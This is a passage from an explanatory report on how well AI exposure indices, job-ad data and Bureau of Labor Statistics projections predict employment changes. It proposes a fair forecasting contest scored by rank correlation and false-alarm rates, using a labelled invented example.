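Exposure scores were more useful for detecting job-market problems among young workers. Anthropic found that after ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 became about 14% less likely to start a new job in highly exposed occupations than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant, but older workers showed no such fall, and most of the gap opened in 2024. This agrees with the Stanford payroll data. Anthropic's unemployment test is less informative about people starting their careers because it relies on previous occupations. It could also detect only changes of about one percentage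 point or more.

An occupational score could not have predicted the difference by age, because a 23-year-old programmer gets the same score as a 50-year-old one. Scoring the ads themselves would have wrongly suggested that senior workers were at greater risk, because *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* found that ads for senior jobs tended to be more exposed than ads for junior jobs in the same occupation. Only payroll records showed that younger workers were worse off.

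Edlich and Slok's result for pay is harder to accept. They found that real wage growth in exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but the Stanford study found little difference in base pay. The largest fall, 24.3%, was among service workers. Low-paid workers had received unusually large pay rises after the pandemic, so their pay growth could have slowed even without AI.

Higher exposure is sometimes associated with better outcomes. Frank and colleagues also examined university syllabuses and found that graduates got jobs faster after ChatGPT's release if their courses had covered more of what language models can do. Graduates who entered highly exposed occupations also earned more in their first jobs. This may be because the courses attracted more able students, but a student who avoided them because of a high exposure score might have made a mistake.

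### How US official forecasters use exposure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff start from past trends and adjust them only where they find convincing evidence of a change. Exposure scores help them choose which occupations to study. BLS first used the 2021 index by Felten and co-authors, and later the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

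On August 27, 2026, BLS published its own exposure categories alongside projections for 2025 to 2035. The technology news site TechInformed reports that the categories combine five outside sources, three on what AI could do and two on how people use Claude and Copilot. The categories are low, moderate, high and very high, and 206 occupations are rated very high. BLS warns that the categories do not distinguish between AI automating work and AI assisting workers, and that they are not forecasts of employment.

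The projections show why BLS treats exposure separately from employment. Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but BLS expects employment to fall by 5% for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4% for web developers, compared with 3.5% growth for all jobs. Even where BLS projects a steep decline, AI may be only part of the reason. It expects employment of word processors and typists to fall by 34%, partly because other workers now do their own typing.

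Anthropic compared observed exposure with the previous set of BLS projections. For every 10 points of exposure, projected growth over the decade was 0.6 percentage points lower. An occupation with a score of 75%, like computer programmers, would be projected to grow 4.5 points less than one with a score of zero. Beta showed no such relationship. Anthropic treats the relationship with observed exposure as some validation of its score, but it shows that two forecasts agree, and no one can yet check either against employment in 2034. The forecasts also share an input, since Anthropic built its score from the ratings that BLS used to choose occupations for study.

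BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* found that the agency's 2014–24 projections had the right direction for 86% of occupational groups. Predicting growth for every group would probably have scored well too, because the decade had strong growth. Anthropic notes that government projections have added little to a straight-line extension of past trends. Any new forecasting tool should have to be more accurate than that extension.

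### A fair contest

A fair test of indices and ads would need three steps:

1. **Save everything on one date.** The researcher saves the exposure scores and a copy of the ads, because Lightcast later revises its history.
2. **Make four forecasts for each occupation.** The first uses only the past trend in employment. The others add the index, the ads, and both.
3. **Wait, then score them.** After one, two and three years, the researcher compares the forecasts with actual employment.

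The four forecasts can come from one equation:

*forecast growth = a + b × past growth + c × exposure + d × recent change in ads*

The trend forecast leaves out the last two terms. The researcher must estimate all the coefficients from data available before the saved date, or the equation will only describe what has already happened. This is difficult for *c*, because there are only a few years of experience with generative AI. One option is to estimate the equation on data from 2023 and 2024 and use it to forecast 2025 and 2026.

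Researchers also need to choose their definition of exposure before they see the employment figures. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used seven AI models to rate nearly 19,000 combinations of task and occupation. It disagreed most with the main 2023 benchmark about how much weight to give tasks that need software nobody has built yet, a choice that no data can settle. A researcher who chose the weight after seeing the employment figures could make the index look better than it was.

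**Ranking.** *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) describes a suitable measure, the Spearman rank correlation. It compares the forecast order of occupations with the actual order:

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

*d* is the difference between an occupation's forecast and actual rank, and *n* is the number of occupations. A score of 1 means the forecast and actual rankings match exactly, and 0 means they have no relationship. In this invented example, rank 1 has the weakest employment growth.

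| Occupation | Actual rank | Trend alone | Exposure index | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Customer service agents | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountants | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Programmers | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Nurses | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Rank correlation** | | **0.8** | **0.4** | **0.7** |

The index and the ads both correlate positively with the outcome, so a researcher who studied only one of them could conclude that it predicts employment. But neither predicts it as well as the past trend does. They could still be useful if adding them to the trend improved the forecast, so the comparison needs to include those combined forecasts too.

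Job postings are useful as an early warning when they turn before employment does. A fixed exposure index can't give that warning because it doesn't change over time. An index updated as AI improves could, if its developers stated in advance how soon employment should respond.

**False alarms.** Each tool should flag the same number of occupations, since one that flags more will catch more declines by luck. Suppose 80 of 800 occupations end up with employment at least five points below trend, and each tool flags 100. Flagging at random would catch about 10 of the 80. A tool that caught 30 would be much better than chance, though 70 of its 100 alarms would still be false. Measuring declines against the trend also avoids giving credit for predicting that typist jobs, already in long decline, will keep declining.

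A win for ads would not, by itself, show that AI was the cause.

No published study appears to have compared how well job postings and exposure indices predict later employment. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) comes closest. It tests how well language models predict US job postings by sector, and also uses a dataset of projected changes in occupations due to AI. Neither dataset records later employment. *New Data Sources and Opportunities for Forecasting Labor Demand and Skills Mix* (2023) considers whether online job ads could improve official occupational forecasts, but focuses on measurement problems.

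A small version may already be possible. The World Bank researchers downloaded their Lightcast data in July 2025, so their copy shows the ads as they looked then, and beta already existed. If Lightcast's licence allowed it, someone could use the ads and beta to forecast employment for the following year and check the results against payroll records. Anthropic's observed exposure came out in 2026, so it could only be included in a later round.

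### What the record allows

No one has yet tested job ads directly against exposure indices, and the available studies allow only a rough comparison because they cover different years, workers and outcomes. In at least one case, ads provided information that an exposure score lacked. Programmers have the highest observed exposure score, so anyone relying on that measure alone would not have expected the recovery in ads for software developers by mid-2026.

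| Tool | Got right | Got wrong | Cannot yet be scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | Large losses among telemarketers and switchboard operators | Added nothing to routine-task measures in 2013–18 | What technology can do by 2033 |
| Scores for generative AI | Weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations | Gave no hint that experienced workers would escape, and often rated growing occupations as highly exposed | Employment over a decade, and when losses will start |
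| Job ads | Weaker prospects for new entrants | Total US openings fell by a third after March 2022 while employment grew | Whether they improve on past trends for individual occupations |
| BLS projections | Direction of change for 86% of occupational groups in 2014–24 | Added little to past trends | The effects of AI by 2035 |
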